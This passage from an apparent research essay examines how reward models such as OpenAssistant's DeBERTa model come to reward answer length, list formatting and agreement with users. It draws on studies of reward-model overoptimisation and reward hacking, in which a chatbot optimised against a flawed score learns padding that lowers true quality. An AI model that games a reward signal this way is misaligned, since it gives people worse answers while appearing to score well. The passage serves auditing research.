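The DeBERTa model is a convenient case because *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) studied how training changed what appears to be the same model. OpenAssistant trained an earlier version on three sets of comparisons, covering answers to questions, summaries and responses to synthetic instructions. For the later version, it added 160,800 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

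Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text in the added pairs for the presence or absence of 19 properties. They then fitted the reward model's scores with the equation

score = αᵢ + Σ βₖtₖ,

where αᵢ is a baseline for prompt i, tₖ is 1 if the text has property k and 0 otherwise, and βₖ is the number of points that the property adds when the others are held constant. They call βₖ the property's feature imprint. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. These are properties of texts, so an imprint measures what the score rewards and leaves open which internal signal is responsible.

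Their labels also suggest how an unintended property could gain weight. In 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo could not tell the two answers apart by helpfulness or harmlessness. A property that both answers share drops out of the preference loss, so on those pairs only other differences, such as length, could gain weight. This argument is approximate because the labels are yes-or-no, and two answers marked "helpful" may still differ in how much they help.

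The raters' marks are also an imperfect record of the intended standard, so some of the model's apparent errors may be errors in the data. The later model disagreed with the raters on 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on only 34% of the pairs where both versions of the model disagreed with them, compared with 86% of the pairs where both versions agreed with them.

To find out why training reinforced the length direction, an auditor would need to count how often the preferred answer was the longer one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counted other properties this way in 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, which many reward models learn from. Raters preferred the answer formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when only one was, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it.

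A modest imbalance like this can produce a much stronger preference in the model. If a model's only information about two answers were that one was a list, it would fit the record best by giving the list a 65.5% chance of being preferred, and would therefore score the list higher every time. In tests where a language model had rewritten answers as lists, the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied chose the list 89.5% of the time. People liked the lists too, so this preference was closer to human judgement than the other preferences the study measured. Averaged over five properties, including length, the correlation between a property's presence and choices on the rewritten pairs was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

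For the DeBERTa model, the auditor should do a separate count for each of the four data sets. A longer summary usually leaves less out, but a longer answer to a harmful request may do more harm. If the longer text was preferred for different reasons in each set, no single property explains all the weight that the length direction gained.

### Which descriptions still fit

The studies mean different things by "length", so even a complete count of word lengths wouldn't settle what the direction is for. Fein and colleagues' wordy solutions usually spell out more steps. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example about the benefits of exercise, the wordy version adds kinds of exercise, a recommended duration and the name of a stress hormone. Models in their tests preferred wordy versions 60.1% of the time, but a reader who wanted details might reasonably prefer them too.

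*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a corresponding example that isolates padding much better. One answer says that the user should expect about 70% accuracy, and the other says this and then repeats it in different words. The repetition doesn't make the second answer more thorough, so a higher score for it supports interpreting the feature as "length" or "amount of text".

The location of a signal in the network is weaker evidence. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) ranked the neurons of two reward models by how closely their activity followed answer length. In most cases the neurons most closely associated with biases were in early layers, and the paper suggests that the models compute these properties with shallow processing. That favours "length" over "thoroughness", since judging whether an explanation is complete presumably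 takes more computation. But the direction p is in the last layer, and later layers could combine an early length signal with other information.

A direct test would vary length and thoroughness separately and measure p · h rather than the score. If padding alone raised p · h as much as a fuller explanation of the same length did, the result would favour length under Neander's account. Under Millikan's account, the answer would still depend on why the raters chose longer answers.

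### Rewriting answers and scoring them again

An auditor who knows how a company will use the model can run similar rewrites on the company's own questions. A system built by He and colleagues automates the search for behaviours to test. It takes two answers that a reward model has scored and proposes a behaviour that might explain the difference, such as "uses a friendlier tone". Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The proposal passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

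Plausible explanations often failed this test. For three reward models, GPT-4o's proposals passed in both directions 35% to 38% of the time. Proposals from an older method, which picks from a fixed list of attributes, passed 19% to 23% of the time. He and colleagues then trained smaller language models on the results of earlier rewrites, which raised the rate to between 38% and 48%. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the rewriting, but an auditor still shouldn't accept a fluent explanation of a score without testing it.

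From 50 pairs scored by one model, RM-Mistral-7B, the system found six behaviours that seemed to raise the score without improving the answer. They included "verbosity padding", a polished style and repeating the details of the user's question. He and colleagues added these behaviours to rejected answers and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better answers. As a control, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test made of answers that exploit such weaknesses.

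| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

For every model, training on ordinary data produced more than half of the improvement that targeted training did. Without a control like this one, a better score after targeted training is therefore weak evidence that the targeted behaviour was causing the problem.

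*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rewrites during training. It applies fixed rules to simplify the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred answer, leaves the rejected answer unchanged, and measures how much the gap between their scores changes. If simplifying the preferred answer cuts its lead from 1.0 points to 0.6, the change is 0.4, and the pair gets 0.6 of its usual weight in training. A pair loses more weight if the simplified answer scores below the rejected one. On the hard questions in the RM-Bench test, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion.

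When Liu and colleagues measured every pair only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on the hard questions fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Only repeated measurement gave the full improvement. How much a pair rewards a superficial property therefore depends on what the model has already learned, and an auditor can't determine it from the pair alone. The rewrites also came from the training pairs, so someone assigning a feature a function in deployment would have to repeat the test on the questions and answers expected there.

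Rewriting shows how the score responds to a property, but a signal has a deployment function only if that response also helps. Fein and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of whether it does for the length direction. Averaged over their five reward models, removing the direction lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. When they used the models to pick the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, removing it raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Both differences are small, and averages can hide opposite effects in different models, but the results illustrate how a signal could have a deployment function for one use and none for another.

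The measure of success can also determine the result in advance. Fein and colleagues repeated the best-of-64 test on general questions from the AlpacaEval collection, where removing a length direction improved the length-corrected win rate for four of the five models. A company that wants detailed answers might not accept that correction.

### When another model searches for high scores

Reward models are built to train chatbots, and picking the best of 64 answers is a mild version of that use. During training, a reward model's errors help determine which answers it scores next, because the chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly.

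In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimised answers against a second reward model that imitated it. The second model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern known as reward-model overoptimisation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that conclusions drawn from this about deployed systems rest on an artificial standard, since the gold model is only a stand-in for people.

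Researchers measure the strength of optimisation by the divergence K between the chatbot's new answers and its original ones. K is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the new answers, where π is an answer's current probability and π₀ its original probability. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rises in proportion to √K, then starts to fall beyond some value K*, which must depend on how many comparisons the developers used to train the reward model.

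An example with length reproduces this pattern. Let ℓ be the length of an answer, measured in standard deviations above the original chatbot's average, and suppose that it follows a normal distribution. The reward model's score is ℓ, and the answer's true quality is ℓ − ℓ²/4. Extra length then improves an answer up to two standard deviations above the average, which covers about 98% of what the original chatbot writes, and harms it beyond that. For a given K, the highest average score comes from moving the whole distribution up to an average length of √(2K). The average quality changes by

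√(2K) − K/2.

| K | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Correlation between length and quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | −0.94 |
| 18 | 6 | −3 | −0.98 |

Answer length is an excellent indicator of high quality at the start, but by K = 8 it indicates low quality equally well, even though no weight in the reward model has changed. Only about three in 100,000 of the original chatbot's answers would have been as long as the new average, so an auditor who sampled them would probably have seen no sign of the problem.

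*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect exactly in another small model and shows that the size of a reward model's worst error does not reliably predict the damage. It compares two flawed rewards that both overrate some answer by as much as 0.9. The first overrates answers that are poor and initially rare. As optimisation against it gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. A more restricted search never concentrates on those answers and ends at 0.60. The second reward overrates an answer that is already common, and the same restricted search can end with a true reward of only 0.04. An auditor therefore needs to know both how badly the model overrates answers and how easily the chatbot's training will reach them.

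The problem also occurs in direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines there at high K. Correcting one feature may not be enough, since Lamparth and colleagues' penalty on length made their chatbot sound more confident.

For a reward model that will train a chatbot, the relevant inputs therefore include answers nobody has written yet. An auditor can approximate them by generating several answers to each question and keeping the one that scores highest, then asking people to judge its quality. Repeating this with 4, 16 and 64 answers per question shows whether quality keeps rising with the score. Running the same test with the length direction removed shows how much of any decline in quality comes from that direction.

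### What each account implies for the DeBERTa model

The evidence about the present role of the DeBERTa model's length direction is fairly strong, but the evidence about its history is much weaker. The table lists the conclusions this evidence supports.

| Account | Function of the direction | A high score for padding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training history, by what made the signal useful (Millikan) | thoroughness if raters chose longer answers for their content, length if they chose by length | a mistake in the first case, correct in the second |
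| Training history, by what the signal responds to (Neander) | probably length or amount of text, until someone tests the direction on pure padding | correct if padding raises the signal |
| Deployment: choosing correct solutions to mathematics problems | none shown | an error by the model |
| Deployment: training a chatbot | depends on how far the training moves the chatbot's answers | an error by the model if the company wants helpful answers |
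| Causal role only | none beyond raising the score of longer answers | an error only by a standard that someone has chosen |

The third row is based on Fein and colleagues' experiment, in which the DeBERTa model did no better than chance at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones when the two were about equally long. When the correct solution was much wordier, the model was usually right. The length direction could explain that success even if the model cannot recognise correct mathematics, and it would make the model wrong just as often if the incorrect solutions were the wordier ones.

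### What an auditor can write

An auditor who reported that "the model has a verbosity detector" would leave the reader to guess which texts it responds to, whether the model uses it and what would count as a failure. The published evidence supports a longer and more modest statement:

We tested a direction in the last layer of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model that separates wordy from shorter correct solutions to school mathematics problems. Removing the direction reduced the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067, so the model uses it. The wordy solutions also contained more explanation, so the direction may track explanation as well as length. We do not know why raters preferred longer answers in the training data, so we do not assign the direction a function based on its training. We judge the model by whether it scores correct solutions above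 incorrect ones, regardless of length. By that standard, a higher score for extra words alone is an error. These findings may not hold for answers from a chatbot trained on this model's scores, which we have not tested.

A different test could remove each limit in the statement. Scoring pure padding would show more precisely what the direction responds to. Asking the original raters to compare short, complete answers with long, padded ones could support a claim about the direction's training function. Running the best-of-64 test, with people judging the winners, would show whether the statement holds under stronger optimisation.

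An auditor would have to make a weaker claim about agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. When the researchers removed a direction for agreement, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other loss. Users are often right, so agreement and correctness may share much of the same signal. The auditor can report how often the score favors a user's wrong suggestion on a named set of questions, but has not yet isolated a feature whose function could be described as detecting agreement.
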